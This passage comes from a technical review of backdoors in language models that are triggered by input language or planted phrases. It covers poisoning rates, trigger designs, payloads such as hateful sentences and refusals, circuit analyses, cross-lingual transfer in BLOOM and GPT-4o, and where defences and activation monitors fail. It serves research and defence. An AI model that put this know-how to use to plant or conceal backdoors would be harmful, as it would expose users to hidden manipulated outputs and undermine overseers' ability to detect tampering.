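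The version of the attack meant to work on any task partly tests whether the trigger is a by-product of translation. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 100 conversational sentences that GPT-4o wrote directly in the trigger language, and on variants of a few more, instead of using sentences from mBART. The test questions still came from mBART, yet with a French trigger on DeepSeek the payload appeared on most of them. That model can't have depended on mBART's habits, because it saw none of mBART's sentences during poisoning. But GPT-4o's sentences are also machine-made, and neither version of the attack was tested on questions written by French or German speakers, so the result doesn't show how the backdoor responds to ordinary users.

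Translation may also explain why Mongolian and Thai were weaker triggers than the other ten languages in the same test. Poor translations could have weakened the link between language and payload, but Wang and colleagues give no measure of translation quality. They suggest instead that the tokenizer had no entries for many words in these languages and replaced them with a single "unknown" token. This explanation fits their model poorly, because a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes doesn't need an "unknown" token, and Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that the Llama-3 tokenizer splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces.

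### Evidence on script and language inside models

Whether a model could learn the language rule separately from the character rule depends on whether it keeps the two kinds of information apart. Researchers have studied this mostly in models without backdoors. Several of them use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the numbers inside a model into thousands of features, of which only a few are active on any one text. They then compare the sets of active features, A and B, for two texts by their Jaccard overlap:

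J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. It is 1 when the two sets of features are identical and 0 when they share no features.

In the Serbian study, Karne compared 300 sentences across scripts, languages and wordings in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The Cyrillic and Latin versions of the same Serbian sentence had an average overlap of 0.73 in their active features, while a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic, had an overlap of 0.50. At about 15 active features per sentence, which is typical of this set-up, that is roughly 13 and 10 shared features. Changing the language thus altered the model's internal state more than changing the script did.

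Karne's smaller study, with 30 sets of sentences, also supports this. The tokenizer gave the two Serbian scripts no tokens in common, yet the same sentence in both scripts had an overlap of 0.58, averaged over five sizes of Gemma. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences had 0.19. The gap between the last two figures may reflect features that respond to Serbian in either alphabet, which a true language trigger would need. For the same sentence in both scripts, the overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion).

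Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They identified neurons and features active mainly for particular languages, then checked whether the same ones responded after software had converted the text to Latin letters. For languages with a non-Latin script, the overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero, so romanized Hindi activated largely different neurons and features from both Hindi in its usual script and English. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The larger models could translate romanized text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain the separation.

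Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the original and shuffled versions often exceeded 0.7. The units that Verma and colleagues studied therefore seem to respond more to letters and word pieces than to grammar. Replacing the activity of neurons specific to Devanagari Hindi with its average value on English text made a small Llama model switch to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons that respond to Hindi in both scripts changed little.

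The two studies used different text and counted different things. Karne argues that romanized text is rare and largely artificial, so romanization changes how familiar a text is as well as its script, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in ordinary use. Karne also counted every active feature at the end of a sentence, many of which reflect what the sentence is about, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that tell languages apart. A model can represent a sentence's meaning similarly in both scripts and still encode which script it uses. This would also reconcile Verma and colleagues' results with *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration that cites experiments in which models encoded concepts identically for native and romanized input. A language trigger depends on the units that distinguish languages, so Verma and colleagues' results are more relevant here.

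A feature assigned to one language may respond to a script that other languages share. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists one feature assigned to Bulgarian that responds to single Cyrillic letters in both Russian and Bulgarian text, and another that responds to common Bulgarian suffixes. A backdoor that used the suffix feature would be closer to a trigger for Bulgarian than one that used the letter feature, which would also fire on Russian.

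Gurgurov and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Wang and colleagues also used in their poisoning experiments. They fed it Hindi and Arabic sentences in native and Latin letters and trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart from the model's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance in early layers and were nearly perfect in late ones. Adding the average difference between the two versions' activations while the model wrote in other languages pushed Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. In the opposite direction, Polish drifted towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic script. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the difference captures a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin scripts, although they derived it from only two languages.

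Speech-recognition models show a similar separation. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) describes steering a model to transcribe one language in the script of another, such as Italian in Cyrillic. Both steering experiments change the script a model writes, but a language trigger depends on the text it reads, so the classifiers are more direct evidence for a backdoor.

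When the trigger language has a non-Latin script, a backdoor could easily rely on a coarse contrast of this kind. A backdoor with a Russian trigger could activate on any text outside the Latin alphabet, including Greek and Thai. German, French and Italian share the Latin alphabet with English, so script can't distinguish them from it. Since Wang and colleagues planted triggers in all three, this kind of backdoor doesn't need a change of script. These triggers must depend on something finer, which could be the language itself or a set of tokens.

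For the alternative scripts in the table, the evidence suggests that a backdoor planted with Cyrillic Serbian would probably carry over at least partly to Latin Serbian, and more so in larger models. One planted with Tibetan in its own script would probably carry over poorly to romanized Tibetan. Uyghur is harder to predict because all three of its scripts are in use, but a model may have seen very little Uyghur in Latin or Cyrillic. These are inferences from models without backdoors, and even if a model represents both language and script, poisoning could link either one to the payload.

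### One trigger word in two scripts

Beniwal and colleagues reported a difference of less than 1 per cent between a trigger token in Latin letters and the same token in Devanagari. They conclude from this that the spread of a backdoor between languages does not depend on script similarity.

Their detailed results contradict the reported difference for Hindi sentences. In one Gemma model, they poisoned 800 English examples, about 3.3 per cent of the training set for all six languages. The model then produced the payload for 92.6 per cent of triggered Hindi sentences with the Latin token and 0.4 per cent with the Devanagari token. When they poisoned Italian examples instead, the rates were 90.0 and 0.4 per cent. For test sentences in the other five languages, the two tokens have identical rates to the last decimal place, in all three models and at all three poisoning rates. Separate experiments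 would almost never produce such a match, so the researchers may have re-measured only the Hindi figures. They don't explain the discrepancy.

Even if the difference really is under 1 per cent, that would not show that a language trigger works regardless of script, because only the inserted token changed script. Equal success rates for two spellings would show that an attacker can plant either one, but not that a model trained on the Latin spelling would respond to the Devanagari one. Five of the six languages also use the Latin alphabet, so the only evidence for the wider claim about script comes from Hindi.

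### An experiment that would separate the rules

Serbian makes a small test possible because it has two ordinary scripts and shares one of them with Russian. A researcher would fine-tune a model on clean English questions and on Serbian questions that a program has translated into Cyrillic, with a harmless fixed sentence as the payload. A fixed sentence lets the researcher count exact matches without relying on another model as judge. Three test sets would then be enough to tell the pure rules apart:

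| Rule the model learned | Serbian in Latin letters | Russian | English, translated into Serbian and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Fires | No | No |
| Not English | Fires | Fires | No |
| Cyrillic characters | No | Fires | No |
| Machine translation | No | No | Fires |

Serbian and Russian speakers should write the questions for the first two sets, so that they contain no trace of translation. The questions should use the same multiple-choice format as the training data, because a model that had learned the format as part of the trigger would otherwise appear to have no backdoor. Two further sets of Serbian in Cyrillic, one written by people and one machine-translated, would reveal a combined rule. If the payload appeared on the translated set but rarely on the human-written one, the trigger would be Serbian that reads like a translation. A baseline model without the backdoor should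 also answer every set. If the payload never appeared in a set of 300 questions, its true rate would be below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The second step is to train another model with one addition, clean Russian questions machine-translated from English. These examples are non-English, Cyrillic and machine-translated, but they have proper answers. A model that followed any of the three unwanted rules would get them wrong in training, so training would push it towards something specific to Serbian. That could still be a rule about letters that Serbian has and Russian lacks, such as љ and њ. Macedonian also uses those letters, so it makes a good final test if the researcher keeps it out of the training data. If the backdoor fires on Serbian in Latin letters but not on Macedonian, the model has learned something close to a real language trigger. If it fires on Macedonian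 but not on Latin-script Serbian, the model has learned the letters. A German version could use clean Dutch in training and hold back Danish for the test, but German has no second script in everyday use for checking the character rule.

Wang and colleagues could test part of this without new training by giving the questions they translated for one trigger language to a model trained with a different one. Mongolian is usually written in Cyrillic but is unrelated to Russian, so testing the Russian-triggered model on Mongolian questions would show whether its trigger was mainly the script. Testing the Portuguese-triggered model on Spanish questions would show whether a closely related language also activates the backdoor.

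Wang and colleagues report neither this check nor the full experiment. The studies of script and language described above did not plant backdoors. Another group may have run the full experiment, but the published results for *BadLingual* do not show which of the four rules its models learned.

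## How a model represents language and what planted triggers do with it

A model can use a language as a trigger only if something inside it varies with the language of the input. Researchers have found such differences in the single neurons, attention heads and overall patterns of layer activity of ordinary multilingual models. Two studies from 2026 looked inside models with a planted trigger and compared the trigger's effects with those of ordinary French and German text.

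### Where ordinary models register language

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Both add their results to the list of numbers that represents the token. An MLP contains units called neurons.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, gave the open model Llama-2 Wikipedia text in seven languages and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They scaled a neuron's seven frequencies to sum to 1 and computed the entropy:

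H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the scaled frequency for language k. The entropy is about 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all seven languages and 0 for a neuron active in only one. The researchers took the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, dropped those that were rarely active in any language, and called the rest language-specific. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, this gave about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons.

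A cut-off of this kind will always yield some neurons, so the real evidence comes from switching them off. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 10. Without the French neurons, the average grade for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50, while switching off randomly chosen neurons gave 4.22. The grade for Spanish answers also fell, from 3.51 to 2.29, but Japanese answers hardly changed, so the "French" neurons serve related languages as well.

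Most of the language-specific neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that early layers convert text in any language into a common form close to English, and that late layers convert the result back. *LangFIR* (2026) cites work by Wendler and colleagues that found a similar progression. The distribution may differ between models, since *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that the same method placed most of Llama-3.1-8B's language-specific neurons in layers 24 to 28 of 32.

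Attention heads also carry information about language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) located these heads with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first. Here the two inputs were lists of example translations, one with every translation in the target language and one with translations in other languages. In Gemma-3-12B, only about five of 1,024 heads had a marked effect. These heads were mostly different from those that kept a translation faithful to its source. When the researchers disabled the language heads, the models could no longer write in the requested language.

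A language can also appear as a pattern across the whole list of numbers for a token, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) averaged these lists for 50 sentences in one language and for their English translations, then selected the 400 positions where the two averages differed most. The paper then asked the model to translate English sentences without naming a target language. Overwriting the selected positions in one middle layer could switch the output to the chosen language. Overwriting more positions made the switch more reliable but the translations worse.

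Mostly the same positions stood out from the middle layers to the last one, so the language signal persists across layers. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) likewise describes late-layer language features that seem to be inherited from earlier layers. However, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that an intervention can reliably change the output language only at layers where languages share enough structure and are still distinct enough to separate.

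Related languages share more of these positions. With a variant of the method that needs no English translations, Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 positions, French and Spanish shared 152, and French and Japanese shared 88. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39.

Most of these studies, like the steering experiments on script, concern the language a model writes rather than the one it reads. The two are usually the same, because chatbots tend to answer in the language of the question. A text's language is also easy to detect from a model's internal numbers. *CLaS-Bench* reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers, identified the language with over 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14 onwards in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

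### The Gaperon triggers and the choice of a harmless payload

The most closely studied planted triggers are three-word Latin phrases that make the Gaperon models continue English text in another language. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained French-English models of three sizes on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted two such phrases during pretraining, one for French and one for German. Each phrase appeared in 25,600 passages, and the models saw each passage once. They estimate that the trigger made up between 0.000025 and 0.00005 per cent of all training tokens.

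After training, they inserted the phrases into 1,000 documents that the models had not seen. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model size | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

As a payload, a change of language is harmless and easier to study than a harmful one. Souly and colleagues, who used the same kind of payload, explain that a backdoor for obeying dangerous requests cannot be tested during pretraining, because a model without safety training obeys such requests anyway. A sudden change of language is abnormal at every stage of training. Software can detect it, and greater capability alone doesn't raise a model's score. Kulumba and colleagues add that harmful triggers can also damage a model's behaviour on other inputs, which would be a problem in a model that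 other people will download and adapt.

In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned data in the resumed training from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The number of poisoned samples again mattered more than the percentage.

They also added five fully poisoned batches, about 5,000 samples, near the end of a pretraining run of 143,000 batches. This planted a working backdoor, but the model also began to switch languages after some phrases that resembled the trigger. With further clean training, attack success declined slowly, while the mistakes on similar phrases soon almost disappeared. The researchers' pretraining backdoors did not survive the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, although they caution that they tested fairly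 small models and only supervised fine-tuning. The two 2026 studies used pretrained Gaperon models, so they describe a trigger at its strongest.

### What the trigger shares with ordinary French and German

Both studies come from Inria, the French research institute that made the Gaperon models, and share several authors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether the trigger works through components the model already uses for French and German or through new ones.

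The researchers took 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data ended. They split each passage into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each trigger, they wrote ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the trigger, to separate the trigger's effect from the effect of any odd Latin phrase.

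To find the heads that carry the trigger's effect, they placed a fake trigger between an English context and a French continuation. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its average output when the real trigger was present, and measured the change in the probability of the continuation's first token, y:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

A large Δ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. They measured Δ for every head and kept the ten with the largest values.

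A second search used text with no trigger to find the heads that carry ordinary language information. The continuation was again French, but the researchers compared a French context with an English one. The highest-ranked heads therefore respond to the language of the preceding text, which makes them relevant to language triggers too.

They compared the two lists of ten by Jaccard overlap, the measure described earlier for features, which equals x / (20 − x) when the lists have x heads in common. The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and both languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The expected overlap for random lists is below 0.01. In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

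The ordinary language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, were largely the same as those for French and German. The shared heads are therefore a normal part of the model, not a product of the poisoning. The French and German triggers had more heads in common as model size increased, from three of ten in the smallest model to six in the largest.

The same head could still do different things in the two cases, so the researchers took the head that overlapped most and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German it was close to zero. In the larger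 models, the head's output after the French trigger thus resembled its output after French text but not after German text.

When the researchers disabled the shared heads, German continuations became much harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, the effect was close to zero in the larger models (8B and 24B). The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they had other ways to produce it. In these larger models, the shared heads take part in the switch to French but are not needed for it, so the title's claim of a hijacking fits the German trigger better than the French one.

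A final experiment patched whole layers instead of single heads. Information about the real trigger gathered at its last token within the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the layers, well before the language heads, which are mostly in the upper part of the network.

### The signal's path through the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. The trigger is three Latin words of three tokens each. Its success rate was at least 96 per cent for every order of the words except the complete reverse, where it fell to 69.8 per cent. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries almost eliminated the effect. The backdoor thus responds to the three words more or less as a set, so a filter that searched only for the exact phrase would miss most of the inputs that activate it.

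Their main measure was the difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, between a set of common French tokens and a set of common English ones. They ran the model on an English text with the trigger, then again with noise in place of the trigger, and restored the activity of one component from the first run. The share of the effect that returned is the recovery:

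Recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

The median difference in logits was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that raised it from −0.9 to +2.3 would have a recovery of 50 per cent.

In the first stage of the path, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the representation of the last one. Many heads contribute, each no more than about 3 per cent, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 per cent.

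Almost no component in layers 8 to 30 adds to the effect, but the signal is still present. Replacing the representation at the last token in any single layer eliminated the switch to French, which shows that the signal passes through that token and has no second route at another one. The replacement also risked making the output nonsensical, so it is not a ready-made defense.

The researchers then trained a linear probe in each layer to tell French text from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French in every layer. On triggered text, the probability they gave French stayed near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to almost 1 only in the last layer. The signal that would produce French was present in those middle layers, but the probes could not detect it. Kulumba and colleagues describe it as travelling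 in a subspace orthogonal to the language direction, meaning that it uses combinations of activation values unrelated to those that distinguish French from English.

The MLP of the last layer turns the signal into high scores for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62 per cent. Attention in layer 17 has the next largest effect, about 22 per cent, but its effect varied greatly between prompts and the researchers could not explain its role.

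Noise can also break a model in ways unrelated to the trigger, and in six of ten test cases the model produced repeated characters or fragments of code. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of noise. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1 to 47 per cent, but from layer 7 onwards the two sets of results agreed to within about 3 points.

The evidence does not fully support describing the signal as "orthogonal" to the language direction. Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure that direction as the average difference between a French sentence and its English translation, but the 30 differences agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, there was no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on the patching results, which show that the signal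 is necessary but not how it is encoded. The instability may come from the measurement, because they used only the last token of each sentence, while *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* averaged over all tokens and found a consistent pattern in other models.

The probe results may also have a simpler explanation. A triggered input is English text followed by three Latin words, and it contains no French until the model writes some, so a probe that labels it English is correct. Kulumba and colleagues compared triggered inputs with complete French sentences, but not with English text that leads to French in an ordinary way, such as a request for a translation. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the detour is specific to the planted trigger or happens whenever a model is about to change language.

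### Whether shared heads and a hidden signal conflict

One study concludes that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language components, and the other concludes that the trigger's signal is separate from the model's representation of language. The studies' methods differed in several ways.

| | *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5B, 8B and 24B | 8B |
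| Triggers | French and German | French |
| Replacement for the real trigger | Fake Latin phrases | Noise, or common English words |
| Measure | Probability of the continuation's first token | Scores of French against English tokens |
| Comparison with ordinary language | French context and French continuation | Separate French sentences |
| Components with the largest effect | A few attention heads, mostly late | The last MLP |

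Comparing the findings layer by layer resolves most of the apparent conflict. Both studies find that the trigger is recognized in the early layers. The signal is hidden from probes mainly in layers 17 to 26, whereas the three heads that stand out as shared for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30. The signal could pass through the middle layers in a separate form and join the ordinary language components near the end. Kulumba and colleagues interpret their results this way because they find that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

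The two studies still disagree somewhat about the late heads. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention after layer 17 did not contribute substantially. The other study ranked heads by their effects, but its overlap figures do not include the size of those effects, so a head can be in the top ten and still matter little. That would also explain why disabling the shared heads barely affected French. The studies may agree about layer 17, since it contains one of the heads common to both triggers in the 8B model, but neither study makes this connection.

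The results for German are harder to reconcile. Kulumba and colleagues dropped the German trigger because their measurements on it were too noisy. They attribute the noise to German making up, by their estimate, less than 1 per cent of the training tokens. In the other study, the German trigger in the same 8B model gave the higher overlap and the clearer effect when heads were disabled. Both results may be correct because the studies used different measures, but in that case German is a poor basis for choosing between the two accounts.

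Model size could matter too. In the smallest model, the German trigger's signal first formed at a middle token and moved to the last token around layer 12, which did not happen in the larger models. Nobody has checked whether the hidden stretch exists in the smallest or the largest Gaperon model.

### What this suggests about a language trigger

No published study appears to have traced a language trigger through a model in this way, and Beniwal and colleagues tried and failed to trace a trigger word inside a multilingual model. Claims about how a language trigger works inside a model are therefore inferences from other kinds of backdoors.

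A model has to learn to recognize the Gaperon phrases, because those three words are not a cue in ordinary text. A model with a German trigger could use its existing representation of German, so its early and middle layers might respond to a German question much as a clean model's would.

This limits what a monitor of internal activity can find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests monitoring components known to control a behaviour. That could work in Gaperon, since heads for French have no obvious reason to become active in the middle of an English text. But heads for German should be active in a German conversation, so an alarm based on them would go off for every German speaker, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Probes have a related problem. Those used by Kulumba and colleagues missed a trigger that was present, whereas a probe on a model with a German trigger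 would correctly identify the German but give no sign that anything was wrong.

Disabling the language components is no better as a remedy. It might weaken the backdoor, but the results of Tang and colleagues suggest that it would also make German answers worse, and possibly Dutch ones.

A poisoned model should be easier to tell from a clean one at the point where it connects the language to the payload. If the payload is a fixed insult, the late layers must prepare that sentence, and comparing them with a clean model's on the same German questions might reveal it. Subtly wrong answers would be harder to detect this way. Triggers planted by fine-tuning, like those in *BadLingual*, could also be in different layers from triggers planted in pretraining. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to other kinds of backdoor.

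If a French trigger depended on the positions that French shares with Spanish, Spanish questions could falsely activate it. Neither circuit study tested a language outside the Latin script, so their results don't show how triggers in Russian, Uyghur or Tibetan would behave.

Activation patching could show which parts of a model activate a language-triggered backdoor. A researcher would give a model with a German-triggered backdoor an English multiple-choice question and replace the outputs of its language heads with their averages on German questions. If the model then chose the attacker's option for the English question, the trigger signal would be coming from the same heads that the model uses for ordinary German. If the model began to answer in German but still chose correctly, the signal would come from elsewhere, perhaps the early layers, where individual tokens matter more. Repeating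 the test with averages from Dutch questions would show how specific the signal is to German.

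## Backdoors that spread from one language to others

The components that a model shares between languages would make the input language harder to use as a trigger, but they help an attacker who wants a backdoor to reach many people. If a model treats a Spanish sentence and its Japanese translation alike, poisoned examples in Spanish may be enough to plant a backdoor that Japanese users activate. The trigger is then a separate feature, such as a word or sentence, rather than the language itself. Two groups have measured this transfer in language models, and their results range from almost none to almost total.

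### Transfer in BLOOM

*TUBA*, by He and colleagues, was posted in 2024 and appeared at a conference in 2025. They describe it as the first study of backdoor transfer between languages in general language models, following earlier work on translation systems. The attacker they study can only add examples to a fine-tuning set.

The training set had 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages. The researchers poisoned 1,000 examples in one language, which is 20 per cent of that language's examples and 1.7 per cent of the whole set. They added a short, innocuous remark to the end of each poisoned request and replaced the answer with the payload. At test time they translated the remark into the language of the request. They used four payloads: a fixed hateful sentence in English, a refusal in English with a plausible excuse, a refusal in the user's language, and an answer that opens with the name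 of a defunct company.

Most of the experiments used BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. When one language was poisoned with the hateful sentence as payload, the attack success rate in that language was above 99 per cent. The backdoor spread mainly from Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese, and its success rate passed 50 per cent in some other languages. Poisoning two languages spread it further. The paper's fullest results are for poisoning Spanish and Indonesian together, and the table averages them over the ten unpoisoned languages.

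| Payload | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese | German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence in English | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the user's language | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Company name | 99.1% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues attribute the gap to BLOOM's pretraining text, which included the languages in the first column but not those in the second. German appeared only in a few thousand fine-tuning examples, probably too few for BLOOM to learn that a German remark means the same as a Spanish one. Script doesn't explain the gap, because the backdoor spread almost completely to Chinese but mostly did not spread to German, which uses Latin letters.

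Another of their experiments supports the pretraining explanation. When they kept the trigger in English regardless of the request's language, the average success rate over the twelve languages passed 95 per cent for three of the four payloads, about 35 percentage points higher than with translated triggers. BLOOM could therefore produce the payload in response to a German request, but it failed to recognize the trigger in German.

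Pretraining is a weaker explanation for which languages a backdoor spreads from. Russian and Japanese were also absent from BLOOM's pretraining, yet they were among the four languages from which the hateful-sentence backdoor spread most widely, and the researchers do not explain why.

The abstract reports success above 90 per cent in more than seven of the twelve languages. When Spanish and Indonesian are poisoned, the count is exactly seven for three of the payloads, and three for the payload that refuses in the user's language. These counts include the two poisoned languages.

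Reducing the poison to 5 per cent of the data in each of the two languages, or 0.8 per cent of the whole set, still gave an average success rate above 65 per cent for English refusals, though the two poisoned languages could account for up to 17 points of that. Smaller versions of BLOOM were less affected. For refusals in the user's language, the version with 560 million parameters had an average success rate of about 29 per cent, a little over half that of the largest version. This is more than the two poisoned languages could account for, so some transfer occurred even in a model of that size.

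### Near-total transfer in GPT-4o

He et al. fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which lets customers train some models on their own data but doesn't show them the training process. The data was in a single language, and one fifth of it was poisoned to make the model refuse triggered requests in the user's language. With French data, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked on more than 95 per cent of triggered requests in European languages and more than 80 per cent in Asian ones, except Thai. With Chinese data, the average success rate over all twelve languages was 88.7 per cent.

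GPT-4o averaged 99.5 per cent when the poisoned language was French and 99.7 per cent when it was Chinese. These averages include the poisoned language. Without it, the paper's results for each language average 99.2 and 99.0 per cent.

Thai shows the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o most clearly. Poisoned Thai data gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that worked in Thai but had only 3.7 per cent success in the other languages. The same data gave GPT-4o a backdoor with 95.0 per cent success in the other languages. Since the fine-tuning data were the same, the difference must come from the models. He and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-turbo on too little Thai.

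GPT-4o and BLOOM are harder to compare because their fine-tuning sets differed. Poisoned examples made up 20 per cent of GPT-4o's set and at most a few per cent of BLOOM's. BLOOM's set also included thousands of normal answers in all the other languages, while GPT-4o's included none. GPT-4o's better knowledge of the languages is the most likely reason for its near-total transfer, but these differences probably contributed.

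He et al. conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible. The results for GPT-4o and for BLOOM's different sizes fit this conclusion, but those for two other open models do not. Gemma (7 billion parameters) had an average attack success rate of 95 per cent across three payloads, while Llama 3 (8 billion), which does better on public benchmarks, stayed below 12 per cent for the hateful sentence and the English refusal. Llama 3 scored low partly because it tended to produce the payload in the user's language, and only English output counted as a success. It still trailed the other models when the researchers included answers in the user's language.

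They also tested whether the backdoor in GPT-4o depended on the exact remark. Four paraphrases, translated into each language, all gave success rates above 95 per cent. They take this as a sign that the backdoor depends on the remark's meaning rather than its wording. This is plausible, but all the paraphrases expressed the same opinion at the end of the request, and the paper reports no test with an unrelated remark there. A model that refused any request ending in a stray comment would give the same results, and that rule would transfer easily between languages.

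A backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a remark also transferred to other languages. With sport as the topic and the same two languages poisoned, BLOOM gave the hateful sentence on 78 per cent of German inputs, compared with none for the translated remark. Signs of a topic appear throughout a text, so the model has more to recognize in a language it knows badly. The same row of results lists 9 per cent for Indonesian, which was poisoned, and 98.5 per cent for Japanese, which was not, so the two figures may have been swapped.

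### The 26-language test

The most quoted result from *TUBA* is an average attack success rate of 99 per cent across 26 languages. In that test, the researchers kept the request and the trigger in the language they had poisoned, French or Chinese, and changed only the language in which they asked GPT-4o to answer. The success rate was above 98 per cent for every answer language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7 per cent with French requests and 88.7 per cent with Chinese requests.

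This shows that GPT-4o can refuse in 26 languages once a French or Chinese trigger has activated the backdoor. It doesn't show that a request written in Yoruba would activate it, because the model never had to recognize the trigger in Yoruba. The evidence on request language covers only the twelve languages in the main experiments. Li and colleagues miss this distinction in a later survey, where they state that poisoning one language activates the backdoor in GPT-4o across dozens of languages.

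### Defences and the need for a clean reference

He and colleagues tried four defences on the BLOOM model with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data. ONION, described earlier, filters out words that seem out of place. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on unpoisoned examples, here 500 in each language. BEEAR looks for changes to the model's internal activity that cause unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite them. While the suspect model generates text, CleanGen compares it with a second model. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the languages.

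| Defence | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 1.0% |

ONION did slightly worse than the table suggests, because its averages leave out Chinese, one of the languages where the backdoor worked best. Over the same eleven languages, the undefended rates average 58.8 and 72.4 per cent, so ONION lowered them by about 7 and 9 points. It also helped mainly in a few languages. For the hateful sentence, it cut the French rate from 98.7 to 51.3 per cent but left the Portuguese and Russian rates unchanged. On GPT-4o it helped mostly in English, Japanese and Thai, and the averages for refusals were still 89.3 per cent (French data) and 82.9 per cent (Chinese data).

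CleanGen works on the answer. For each token that the suspect model proposes, it computes

score = p(token | suspect model) / p(token | reference model)

and replaces the token with the reference model's choice when the score is too high. He and colleagues used a threshold of 20. A model with a backdoor gives the first word of the payload a probability near 1, a clean model gives it almost none, and the score is enormous. The check needs no information about the trigger or its language, which is why it worked equally well in all twelve.

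The reference model in this test was BLOOM trained in the same way on a clean copy of the same data. A developer who had that model could use it and discard the suspect one. In practice the reference would come from a public repository and might have a backdoor of its own, so the researchers also tested CleanGen with backdoored reference models. When the reference model had the same trigger but a different payload, the refusal in English, CleanGen removed the hateful sentence entirely. However, refusals appeared in 60.8 per cent of the answers because CleanGen had replaced the suspicious tokens with the reference model's payload. When the reference model had a different trigger, the sports topic, requests about sport drew refusals 55.3 per cent of the time even though the suspect model had no such backdoor. CleanGen treated the suspect model's ordinary words as suspicious because the reference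 model's backdoor favoured a refusal.

Neither test covers two models trained on the same poisoned public data set, which may be the most realistic danger. Both models would give the payload a high probability, so the score would be close to 1 and CleanGen would let the payload through.

### Recomputing the averages for X-BAT

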